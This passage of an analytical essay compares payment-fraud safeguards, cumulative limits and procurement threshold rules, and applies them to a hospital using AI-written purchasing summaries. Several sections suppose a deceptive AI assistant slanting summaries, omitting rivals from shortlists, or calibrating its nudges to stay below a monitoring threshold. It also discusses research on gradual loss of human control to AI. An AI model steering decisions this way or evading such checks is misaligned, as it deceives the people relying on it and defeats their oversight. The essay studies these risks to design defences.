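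| UK reimbursement | Compensation of up to £85,000 per claim | A victim's claim | No, but the victim must realise what happened |
| Brazil, new devices | Cap on each transfer and on the day's total | A device the customer hasn't registered | No |
| Brazil, night hours | Cumulative limit | The time of day | No |
| Brazil, return of funds | Reversal right | Usually a victim's report | No, but someone must notice the fraud |
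| Singapore, new devices | 12-hour wait | Setting up digital banking on a new device | No |
| Singapore, emptied accounts | 24-hour hold or rejection, set off by a cumulative limit | More than half of a large balance leaving within 24 hours | No, the amounts are enough |
| India, proposed in April 2026 and since dropped | One-hour delay | A transfer above 10,000 rupees | No |

British banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Regulations that took effect on 30 October 2024 let them take up to 72 hours more, as HM Treasury explains. To use the extra time, a bank must have reasonable grounds, by the original deadline, to suspect that someone has deceived the customer, and it must need the time to question the customer or someone else, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). A scam that looks like an ordinary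 payment to a builder is therefore not delayed, because the bank has no grounds to suspect it.

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have also had to compensate most victims, usually within five business days. The bank that received the money pays half. The regulator originally set the maximum at £415,000 per claim but proposed cutting it to £85,000 after firms raised concerns about the effect on their businesses (Payment Systems Regulator (2024)). It estimated that the lower figure would cover more than 99% of claims and about 90% of losses.

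This maximum applies only to the refund, so a customer can still send a fraudster £300,000 and have no right to recover most of it. The refund also doesn't reverse the payment. Frontier Economics found that banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to reimburse, so most of the loss moved from the victims to the banks. The hospital group couldn't rely on this rule for its gloves, because the scheme covers only individuals, very small businesses and some charities, and excludes disputes about the quality of goods.

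Brazil relies more on limits that apply whether or not anyone suspects fraud. In 2021 its central bank set a default limit of 1,000 reais on what a person can send overnight through Pix, the country's instant payment system. Since November 2024, customers using an unregistered phone or computer have been limited to 200 reais per transfer and 1,000 a day. These rules work well against kidnappers and phone thieves, but the device limit doesn't protect a victim who pays from her own phone. Brazil also lets victims ask for their money back, and the receiving bank then freezes whatever remains in the account. Criminals often empty that account within minutes, so the central bank has extended the refund process to trace money through later accounts.

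Singapore's banks already make customers wait 12 hours after setting up digital banking on a new device, according to the Reserve Bank of India. In October 2025 they added a safeguard against accounts being emptied quickly. It applies when an account has at least S$50,000 and a payment would bring the total leaving within 24 hours to more than half the balance (Malay Mail (2025)). The bank then rejects the payment or holds it for 24 hours, during which the customer can cancel it. OCBC's *Safety and Security* says customers can't opt out, so a fraudster can't persuade a victim to switch the protection off.

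A patient fraudster can still get around the hold. A victim with S$200,000 could send half of her remaining balance each day, transferring S$175,000 in three days without triggering the hold. On the fourth day she could send the last S$25,000 all at once, because it is below the minimum balance at which the hold applies.

### A delay the victim can waive

The Reserve Bank of India's proposed one-hour delay would have applied to most transfers above 10,000 rupees between individuals and small firms. Payments of that size made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the threshold would have exempted many small payments while excluding little of the money lost to fraud. The customer could have cancelled the payment at any time during the hour.

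She could also have waived the delay for an urgent payment or a payment to someone on her list of approved payees. The bank acknowledged that fraudsters might talk victims into doing this. Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, and a frightened customer with a persuasive caller on the phone would probably waive the delay too.

In November 2026, the Reserve Bank published draft rules without the delay (Panda, *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*, 2026). The draft would instead let customers set limits for each transfer, each payee and each day, and block all new outgoing payments with a "stop switch" (MK, *RBI draft*). Customers could also choose a trusted person, who would have an hour to approve any transfer above a limit the customer had set (Free Press Journal, *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly*,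 2026). The Reserve Bank proposes to introduce most of these measures in July 2027.

Limits that customers set for themselves help if they choose them before the fraudster calls and can't raise them during the call. The trusted-person scheme in the April paper had a good safeguard of this kind, because customers could leave it only after 24 hours. Pix makes customers wait at least a day for a higher limit but applies a lower one immediately. The hospital could do the same by letting its finance director lower the £500,000 cap immediately but making any increase wait a month, even after the board has approved it.

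### What happened to losses in Britain

Frontier Economics compared scams from the first year of the reimbursement rule with those from April to December 2023. After adjusting for the season, it found that losses were about 21% lower under the rule, a drop of £73 million a year. Losses also fell relative to the total value of payments, from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent.

The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, attributes the whole reduction to the policy. Frontier is more cautious because the rule applied to all banks at once, which left no comparison group, and banks had begun to prepare months earlier. More banks had also started checking that the payee's name matched the account. The power to delay suspicious payments took effect in the same month as the reimbursement rule, and the evaluation doesn't measure its effect separately.

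The differences between banks are better evidence that the rule contributed. The five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments reduced that rate by 52–94%. The five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%. The first group had the most to lose from paying half of each refund, and banks told Frontier that this liability had led them to invest in better controls. But the first group also had the most room to improve, and some of its banks may have started with an unusually bad year.

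The data also miss many of the slowest scams. To compare like with like, Frontier counted only losses that victims reported within six months. One firm that represents victims found that its clients took 18 months on average to report investment scams, though they may not be typical. A large fall in short scams could therefore hide a smaller fall, or a rise, in long ones.

Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses to scams involving international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing before the rule and most of them are already counted in Frontier's main figures. The number of scam payments fell at first but increased again in spring and summer 2025, mainly among scams involving smaller sums. Some evidence suggested that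 fraudsters were asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

These shifts could cancel most of the benefit. Banks' extra costs were £44–56 million a year, leaving a net gain of £17–29 million from the £73 million reduction. If Frontier also counts a similar fall in late-reported scams and attributes the whole rise in international scams to the policy, the net result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the policy was worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

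A hospital could try to create the same incentive by making its AI software supplier repay part of any loss that a misleading summary causes. This would be harder to enforce than a bank refund, because the bank's customer can show that her money went to a fraudster, while the hospital would have to prove that the summary led the committee to sign.

Refunds might also make people careless. Frontier found no sign of this among bank customers, but only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed. A procurement committee would know that someone else would cover its losses, so the British result is weak evidence of how the committee would behave.

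### The cost to honest customers

Scam losses are £116 per £1 million sent, so delaying every British payment would hold up about £8,600 for each £1 of scam money. This helps explain why some banks have, as they told Frontier, moved away from simple limits on value towards checks based on the customer, the amount and the type of scam. Targeted checks inconvenience fewer people but, unlike blanket limits, depend on detecting likely scams.

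The Association of Banks in Singapore warned customers to expect more delays, including for legitimate payments, in *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). Fintech News Singapore reports that newspaper readers soon complained, one about a hold on transfers to the customer's own account at another bank. The association and the financial regulator replied that they were refining the measure. Regular bill payments are exempt, and customers can verify urgent payments at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone.

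Frontier concluded that stronger controls had made some British payments slower or more awkward, especially international and cryptocurrency payments, but it couldn't estimate the cost. Use of the payment system kept growing. The draft British regulations made banks liable for any interest or charges caused by a delay, according to Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected*. This protects a customer who misses a loan payment better than one who loses a house purchase because the deposit arrives late.

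Delaying the hospital's largest decisions does much less harm than delaying its smaller purchases. A committee that has spent two months on a five-year contract can wait another week with little disruption, so the rule can apply to every large contract without anyone having to suspect the supplier. The same wait on all 1,000 smaller purchases would sometimes leave a ward without supplies. A hold on the first payment to any new bank account would be a reasonable exception, because it would delay few orders and give staff time to phone the supplier on a number they already had.

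### When waiting helps a deceived person

Fraudsters use urgency and constant pressure to keep victims from thinking, and the Reserve Bank of India expected a one-hour delay to break their influence. Singapore's banks call their own delay a "cognitive break", according to finews.asia's *Singapore Banks Roll Out New Safeguards*. A delay makes sense against a caller who has to keep the victim frightened, because after hanging up the victim may calm down or mention the call to a relative.

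The interval helps only if something in it can change her mind. Suppose she has a 20% chance each day of speaking to someone who recognises the scam. A three-day delay then gives her a 49% chance of finding out in time:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^3 ≈ 0.49

If the fraudster persuades her to keep the payment secret, the daily chance might fall to 2%. The same delay then gives her only a 6% chance, and the bank would have to hold the payment for 35 days to reach 50%. A phone call from someone who knows about scams would do far more than a longer wait. British banks told Frontier that their specialist teams often had to speak to customers directly, which they called "breaking the spell".

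India's trusted person also brings in someone outside the fraudster's influence. This works less well if that person hears only the victim's account. If a mother tells her daughter that the bank's fraud department needs the money moved today, the daughter may believe it too, just as two approvers can believe the same false summary.

Delaying a payment offers little protection when the scammer stays in touch with the victim. In an investment scam, the scammer may talk to the victim every day for months, let her make a small withdrawal to build trust, and answer each of her doubts. If she stays convinced for a year, a 72-hour hold only postpones the payment.

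An AI assistant that hospital staff use every day is more like the investment fraudster than the caller in a hurry. If the committee waits a week before signing, its members may use that week to ask the same assistant about the supplier. It could answer each question with more claims in the supplier's favour, much as GPT-4 did with the Boston Consulting Group employees.

The hospital therefore has to decide what to do during the wait. Someone who hasn't read the summary could call two hospitals that already use the gloves, chosen without using the supplier's list of references. The committee could put its remaining questions to the nurses and the losing bidders, and keep the assistant out of the discussion until after the vote.

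British procurement law already requires something similar. Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies generally have to wait eight working days between announcing the winner of a large contract and signing it, which gives losing bidders time to challenge the decision. The wait applies even if nobody suspects a problem, and losing bidders have good reason to look for mistakes. They may know about a product recall that the summary left out, but they also have an interest in exaggerating it, so someone should check their claims against the official recall notices. The £50,000 purchases are too small for this rule, and no losing bidder is likely to spend a week examining one.

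## Many small coordinated nudges

A source that can't get the £10 million contract past the cap can instead take a little from each of the hospital group's 1,000 smaller purchases. It can do this even if the hospital caps every decision and can reverse every one.

A nudge here changes the probability of a choice by too little for anyone to notice in a single decision. The damage depends on how many nudges there are and whether they push in the same direction.

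### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose hospital staff make 1,000 independent errors of £1,000 each, and each error is equally likely to save or cost the hospital money. Most of the errors cancel out, leaving a typical net gain or loss of about £32,000 (the standard deviation, £1,000 × √1,000). If all 1,000 errors go against the hospital, it loses £1 million, even though each error is still only £1,000.

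Real errors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between any two errors, the typical net result of *N* errors of £1,000 is:

£1,000 × √(*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*])

A correlation of 0.01 between errors is too small to notice by comparing two purchases, but it raises the typical net result of 1,000 errors to £105,000, more than three times the figure for independent errors. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to £318,000.

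Four times as many errors double the net effect if the errors are independent, but quadruple it if they all push in the same direction. Splitting large decisions into small ones therefore lets errors cancel out only if the errors stay mostly independent.

### Thirty purchases that nobody can identify

Suppose one supplier would normally win 20% of the hospital's £50,000 purchases, and slightly warmer wording in the AI-written summaries raises its chance of winning each one by three percentage points. It now wins about 230 purchases a year instead of 200. The extra 30 are worth £1.5 million, yet each is a tenth of the £500,000 cap. Over five years, the nudge shifts £7.5 million to that supplier, three-quarters of the value of the big contract.

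Reversing the purchases would be difficult even if the hospital discovered the slant. Nobody, including the source, knows which 30 of the 230 purchases resulted from the wording. To be sure of undoing those 30, the hospital would have to cancel all 230, including about 200 that the supplier would have won anyway.

The hospital still receives goods for the £1.5 million, so it may lose only part of that sum. If the goods are 10% worse value than the alternatives, it loses £150,000. The loss may be much smaller, since a slight nudge mostly changes decisions that were already close, and choosing the worse of two similar offers costs little. This is a good reason not to treat every slanted adjective as a serious problem. But two offers may look similar only because the summary left out a product recall, and then the wrong choice could be expensive or dangerous.

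### How nudges come to push the same way

Nudges can be coordinated without anyone intending it. If 40 ward managers use the same AI model to compare suppliers, they may all pick up the same slant, just as one biased autocomplete tool shifted many writers' opinions in the same direction. Even if the managers have never met, each may believe that the others' choices confirm their own.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines how a company's training choices affect everyone who uses its model. These choices set the model's basic tendencies. An organisation that buys access can adjust the instructions, and its staff write the questions, but both can influence the answers only within the range that the training allows.

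Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. One asked whether a food company should stop production when contamination was rising but still legal. A small commercial model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic answered each dilemma 50 times, and both always chose the option that favoured values such as safety and honesty. Park then added pressure to choose the other option, such as a warning that the company was close to bankruptcy. This changed the OpenAI model's majority answer in 25% of cases and the Anthropic model's in 1.7%.

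A comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama model suggests that the final training caused much of this uniformity. The version without it leaned towards the safety-and-honesty option in ten of the 20 dilemmas, and the finished version did so in 19. The training also changed how the model ranked five groups affected by a business decision. In Park's tests, the version without the final training put shareholders first 69% of the time, and the finished version did so 28% of the time.

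These results don't show that any model favours a particular supplier. Park also wrote the dilemmas so that one option matched the values AI companies train for, and most people would probably be glad that a model prefers to stop selling contaminated food. It is more worrying for the hospital that two competing companies' models agreed on all 20 dilemmas, because a ward manager who checks one assistant's advice with another company's assistant may get the same slant from both.

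Nudges can also push in the same direction because one party sends them all. A supplier can use a language model to write a different bid for each ward at almost no extra cost, stressing price to managers who are over budget and comfort to those whose nurses have complained about their gloves. This kind of coordination is easier to trace than a shared model's slant because every bid carries the supplier's name. Fear of losing the hospital's business may also deter the supplier.

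Several parties acting together are harder to spot. If three suppliers each gain one percentage point, each wins about 210 purchases instead of 200, which is well within the normal variation from year to year, but together they gain £1.5 million. Suppliers that secretly agree who will win each purchase can keep their usual shares while all raising their prices. A 4% increase across the hospital's £50 million of small purchases would cost it £2 million a year, and a table of each supplier's share would look normal.

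### Steps that are easy to reverse only one at a time

A series of small decisions can also limit later choices. Suppose the hospital starts using a supplier's free ordering software in January. In March it changes its storeroom shelves to fit the supplier's boxes, and in June it trains nurses to use the supplier's products. When the buyer who dealt with other suppliers leaves in October, a memo correctly states that the hospital hardly needs a replacement.

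The hospital could have reversed any of these steps cheaply if it had taken only that one. Suppose undoing one step costs £20,000, and every pair of steps adds another £10,000 because each depends on the other. The cost of undoing *n* steps is then:

*n* × £20,000 + [*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2] × £10,000

Undoing three steps costs £90,000, while undoing ten costs £650,000. The ninth step takes the total past £500,000 but adds only £100,000, so a cap on each step wouldn't block it. An approver who looked at the ninth step alone would see a cost of £20,000.

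An honest assistant can cause this without planning it. If it always recommends the cheapest next step, it will keep recommending the same supplier, because the earlier steps have made that supplier the cheapest. A deceiver who plans it only has to mislead the hospital about the first few steps, and can tell the truth after that.

### Low stakes and slow feedback

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described conditions under which many small mistakes stay manageable. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems also must not be able to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people. Developers can then let the system make mistakes in unfamiliar situations,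 because they can correct it before anything irreversibly bad happens.

Christiano's formal definition has three quantities. The first, *ρ*, is the most that one decision can change the eventual outcome. The second, *k*, is the latency, which is how many decisions pass before developers can train the system on the data from an earlier one. (This *k* is unrelated to the number of manipulated decisions in the earlier formula for money at risk.) The third, *T*, is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of:

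*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

Total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision falls as the system learns from its mistakes. A cap on each decision lowers *ρ*, and faster feedback lowers *k*.

Christiano meant the formula for developers retraining an AI system, but it also gives a rough idea of how quickly a hospital has to learn from its purchases. Suppose a wrong purchase costs £2,000 and the formula's constant is one. If the hospital learns from each purchase before making the next, it loses at most about £63,000 over 1,000 purchases. If five purchases pass before it learns, that limit rises to about £316,000. The worst possible loss, if every purchase were wrong, is £2 million.

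At 1,000 purchases a year, the formula gives a figure below that worst case only if the hospital learns from each purchase within about 12 days, during which it makes about 32 more. If staff take 45 days to notice bad gloves, as in the earlier example, they make about 123 more purchases before then. The formula's figure then doesn't fall below the worst case until the hospital has made about 15,000 purchases, which would take 15 years. Many of the hospital's decisions are therefore small but not low-stakes in Christiano's sense, because their results arrive too slowly.

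The source also must not control the feedback, or the losses can grow in proportion to the number of purchases. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate the true value of every decision, since some effects take years to appear, so he aims only to do well by the best available estimate.

He chose the low-stakes setting because it isolates one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective for an AI system, and he doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He warns that AI systems could still cause huge trouble there if people didn't understand what the systems were doing, because the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". A hospital that caps and delays everything could have the same problem, since the extra time to correct mistakes wouldn't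 help if it didn't know what to correct.

### Losing control a little at a time

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this kind of deterioration. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. It treats power as belonging to decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. In a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition, which is minimal because it would stop being decisive if any of them left. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

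In the model, people can lose power in three ways: organisations can remove them from decisions, give AI systems a share of the decision, or let AI systems choose which options people see. In an interview for RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the third way, agenda control, the most subtle. People don't miss the options an AI system has left out because they don't know about them.

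Agenda control could easily produce the hospital's 30 extra purchases. Suppose leaving a strong rival off the shortlist raises the favoured supplier's chance of winning from 20% to 70%. The assistant would then need to omit that rival from only 6% of shortlists to raise the supplier's average chance by three percentage points. The approvers would still make every decision and could give good reasons for each one.

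The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Boudreaux expects this to be hard to reverse if AI systems make up that coalition. The systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many organisations would be costly. He stresses that each decision to delegate may be reasonable and that the danger comes from the combined effect of thousands or millions of such decisions.

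The mathematics depends on people being able to tell who belongs to a decisive coalition. This is simple when an AI system has a vote, but five committee members who all rely on the same summary still look like five human decision-makers. Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide, but these figures are ambiguous. If the hospital's managers override the assistant half as often as last year, they may have stopped thinking, or the assistant may have improved. The model has an end state, but that doesn't mean any real organisation is close to it.

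Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has good reason to educate them and listen to them. If it could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens.

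The argument is that ordinary incentives push separate decisions in the same direction, even if AI systems don't plan anything together. A company that keeps people in charge of slow decisions loses business to one that doesn't. The loss of human influence then spreads from one area to others, as when companies use profits from automation to lobby for weaker rules. Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone whose job has gone, people rely more on a state that has less need of them.

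Much of this argument assumes that AI will become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship. If people remain essential to many kinds of work, they keep much of their bargaining power. The argument also assumes that people won't manage to coordinate and stop the process in time.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes that second assumption. He objects that such scenarios let technology determine what happens to society and include only feedback that makes things worse. He says they show people moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked protests, new laws and political movements. He expects AI to provoke similar responses, so the trend could reverse, split into different paths or change suddenly.

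This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends present trends. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who address resistance directly by asking whether people would notice and coordinate, and who explain why people might fail to. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting, because he thinks conflict over AI could cause some of the worst disruption. The disagreement is easier to judge in a hospital. Nurses, unions and losing bidders do object to changes they dislike, but only if they notice them, and a three-point shift in one supplier's chances is hard to notice.

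### The South Coast air-quality vote

Many small inputs can also influence a single decision. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas heating. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

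Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* reported that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

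The agency's staff were suspicious and contacted 172 of the people whose names appeared on the emails. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because people chose whether to reply. Someone surprised to hear about an email in their name may be more likely to reply, or may take the question for a scam and ignore it. The agency said it couldn't draw a definite conclusion.

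Staff also found that several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address, and that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. A shared address doesn't prove forgery, since a platform could send messages for people who had agreed to it. Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air board, called the comments fake in a Los Angeles Times opinion article, a stronger claim than the checks support.

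Nobody outside the campaign knows what part AI played. After the newspaper published its report, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign. He said the company uses AI elsewhere in its product and offers clients a tool for writing messages, but he wouldn't explain how it had produced these comments or found the people, citing confidentiality agreements. He also suggested that the three people had forgotten after nearly a year. The company says it contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 messages would mean that fewer than 4% responded, which is not implausible. Environmental groups doubt the denial and asked prosecutors to investigate, but Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026.

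The effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California* that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide". That article was sponsored, and a consultant has good reason to exaggerate his success. Klink also says that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The board heard hours of spoken comments, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), and one member who voted against the rules objected to the cost for households. Still, seven members voted against the rules, and the emails could have changed the outcome by persuading only two of them.

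A cap would have made no difference here, because the emails asked the board to refuse something and a refusal commits no money. The board can reverse its decision, since it sent the proposals back to a committee and can vote on them again. But it had set no date for a new vote when Takemura wrote, and a gas heater that a household installs in the meantime may run for ten years or more. If most of the emails were genuine, the board did its job by listening to the public, but if most were not, one campaign may have helped to delay a health measure.

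A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people said they had never sent the emails written in their names opposing air-quality rules. The group accused of using AI in that campaign had received $150,000 from the oil company Chevron. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, according to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*.

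### When small nudges matter less

Nudges do much less damage when they partly cancel out. Suppose the hospital's managers use ten different assistants, each for 100 purchases, and each assistant is equally likely to raise or lower one supplier's chance by three points. The typical net effect is then about nine purchases, or £470,000, instead of 30 purchases, or £1.5 million. With 100 assistants, it would be three purchases, or £150,000. These reductions depend on the assistants' slants being independent, and Park's results give some reason to doubt that they are.

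Opposing nudges can also cancel out without helping anyone decide well. If supporters of the heating rules had sent 20,000 emails of their own, the board would have received 40,000 emails and still not known what the public thought.

Competition between sources helps more when a rival has evidence to offer, such as a product recall. But a three-point nudge on a £50,000 purchase, at a 10% profit margin, costs all the rivals together an average of only £150, so none of them is likely to look for evidence. They have a much better reason to complain about the year's total of £150,000, if they can find out about it. Competing suppliers also share some interests. All of them gain if the hospital buys more gloves than it needs, so their nudges in that direction add up.

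The objection is weaker still when someone watches the totals. If the hospital knows that a supplier normally wins 200 purchases a year, give or take about 13, then 230 should stand out. After one month, though, the nudge has added only two or three purchases, which could easily be luck. The hospital has to make about 700 purchases, which takes more than eight months, before the expected excess reaches twice the normal variation.

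The count also needs a baseline from before the slant began. If the same assistant has written the summaries for years, 230 purchases will look normal. Even with a good baseline, a supplier may win more often because its gloves have improved, so an unusual total justifies an investigation but doesn't prove manipulation. A source that knows the hospital will investigate any supplier with more than 225 purchases can limit its nudge to one percentage point, which usually keeps the supplier's total below that level and still moves £500,000 a year.

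## Limits on cumulative influence

A cumulative limit restricts the total an organisation commits across many decisions, over a period or to one beneficiary. Suppose the glove supplier can't get its £10 million contract past the cap, so it offers each of the hospital group's 30 wards a separate five-year contract for £333,000. Each contract is under the £500,000 cap, but together they commit about £10 million. A limit of £2 million in new commitments to one supplier in any 12 months would block the seventh contract.

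### Totals by supplier and by period

Before releasing an order, the payment system adds the order's value to everything the hospital has committed to that supplier in the past 12 months. If the total exceeds the limit, the system blocks the order. Knight Capital's systems failed to block orders that exceeded its limit. The 12-month period should move forward each day. If the total restarted every January, the wards could sign six contracts on 31 December and six more the next morning without the system counting them together.

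A rolling total only slows this supplier down. Each contract drops out of the total after a year, while the hospital still owes four more years of payments, so the wards could sign six contracts a year and have all 30 within about four years. For long contracts, the hospital should count everything it still owes, whenever it signed.

A running total of the cost of leaving a supplier should never reset, because steps that are each cheap to reverse can be expensive to reverse together. In the earlier example of the ordering software, a running total would stop the hospital at the ninth step, provided someone works out the cost of undoing all the steps together.

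Limits on established suppliers are harder to set. A supplier that normally wins 200 of the hospital's 1,000 small purchases will exceed 225 by luck roughly one year in 40. If slanted summaries raise its expected total to 230, a hard limit of 225 lowers its average only to about 222, so the supplier keeps most of the gain. A limit of 210 would remove more of the gain, but it would also block an honest supplier about one year in five.

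The total also fails if one owner trades under several names. Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, a draft study of Czech public contracts, describe companies whose shares belonged to whoever held the certificates. No register listed the owners or recorded transfers. Between 2005 and 2010, 277 of these companies won public contracts worth about $1 billion. Anyone who secretly owned five of them could have stayed under a separate limit on each.

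The Czech government banned anonymous shares from 2014. A hospital can ask for the owners' names before it places a first order, and set a low limit for any company whose owners it can't confirm. Some honest new companies will lose business as a result, and a determined owner can still name a relative as the owner instead.

### Rules against splitting

American government buyers follow simpler rules for smaller purchases. In 2025 the government raised the threshold for "micro-purchases", which have the lightest rules, from $10,000 to $15,000, and the threshold for simplified procedures from $250,000 to $350,000, according to the Federal Register (2025). *Part 13* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids buyers to split a larger requirement into purchases below either threshold "merely to" get the easier treatment. A department that needs $60,000 of gloves therefore can't order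 five lots of $12,000 just to avoid the stricter rules.

The word "merely" leaves a gap, because it is easy to write a memo giving another reason for splitting an order, such as that each ward has its own needs. The rule also depends on intention, like the British ban on undervaluing contracts, so it doesn't cover a buyer who splits an order only because an assistant suggested buying monthly.

The government is also rewriting the rule. The new clause in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 13 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) mentions only the higher threshold. HHS, the American health department, has told its buyers to follow the new text instead of the old. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for defence buyers, explains that procedures for micro-purchases are now in a different part of the regulation. The wording may change again, because formal rulemaking started only in June (*FAR Council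 Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026). If a hospital writes its own rule, the rule should cover the smallest orders, because nobody examines those closely.

The law on cash goes further. For decades, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and to count several as one if they know the same person made them on the same day. In 1986 Congress also made it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report, a practice called structuring, even if the money was legally obtained. Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015. He had withdrawn $50,000 at a time until his bank asked why, and then switched to amounts below $10,000.

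Under this law, trying to avoid notice is itself an offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the money was for. But innocent people can produce the same pattern. A shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 at a time because her insurance covers no more than $10,000 in the till. In 2017, a Treasury watchdog reviewed a sample of structuring cases and found that most of the money had come from legal sources. Two years later, Congress restricted tax officials' power to seize such money.

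The hospital can add up all orders for the same kind of goods from the same supplier over 12 months and apply the approval rules to the total, so that nobody has to judge anyone's motives. Ordinary glove orders would soon need the board's approval under this rule, because the 30 wards would spend about £2 million a year at the contract price. The board could approve a forecast at the start of the year and review only spending above it.

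### Contracts just below a threshold

Economists count how many contracts fall at each value to detect whether officials are keeping contracts below a threshold to evade it. If the values reflected only real needs, the curve should be fairly smooth, so a spike just below the threshold suggests evasion.

*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) examined a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which companies to invite to bid for contracts below a new value threshold. Contracts bunched just below the threshold, especially for construction and services. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to companies with hidden owners.

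The 2015 draft gives more detail, though the published figures may differ. Just below the thresholds, Palguta and Pertold found 581 more construction contracts than a smooth curve would predict, 501 more for services and 282 more for goods. Together they made up about 11% of all contracts awarded through the new procedure. The construction spike appeared only after the reform and stayed at the legal threshold even as inflation changed what that sum could buy. Both facts count against an innocent explanation. Construction contracts in this range also cost about nine percentage points more, relative to the official estimate, when a company with hidden owners won them.

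A Hungarian reform in 2011 had similar results. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) finds that giving buyers more freedom below a threshold raised prices, led them to choose less productive contractors and benefited companies with ties to the governing party. An earlier version, *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017), puts the price increase at 6–8% and the productivity loss at 10–12%.

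The earlier version also gives a reason to keep a threshold that people evade. To stay below the limit of 25 million forints (about $90,000), buyers who wanted to favour someone had to make the contract smaller. In the simulations, a low threshold raised contractors' average productivity for this reason, and the best threshold was about 6 million forints. If many of the hospital's orders fall just below a threshold, lowering the threshold may work better than abolishing it.

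Bunching doesn't always do harm. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found plenty of it in Colombia but almost no bad effects around the lower of two thresholds. Buyers had to hold an auction on either side of that threshold, so staying below it gave them a simpler procedure but didn't let them hand the contract to a friend. The harm seems to depend on how much freedom people gain by staying under a threshold.

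Tightening the rules can help. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) reports that after Czech reforms in 2012 and 2016, prices fell where the reforms reduced officials' freedom to choose, except on contracts that went to politically connected companies. Contracts still clustered below the thresholds.

Ivars and Olave Cruz looked for split contracts by searching for groups of contracts from the same buyer with similar types, dates, values and durations. A hospital could run the same search on its own records and would find the 30 ward contracts. A chart of contract values would not reveal them, because £333,000 is far below £500,000. Neither method would find a supplier that wins 30 extra purchases of £50,000, because nobody changed their size.

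### When separate parties count as one

Financial regulators have long dealt with people who split a large holding among several names. American futures rules add together the positions in all accounts that one person controls or has a stake of at least 10% in. They also combine the positions of people who trade under an agreement, even an unspoken one.

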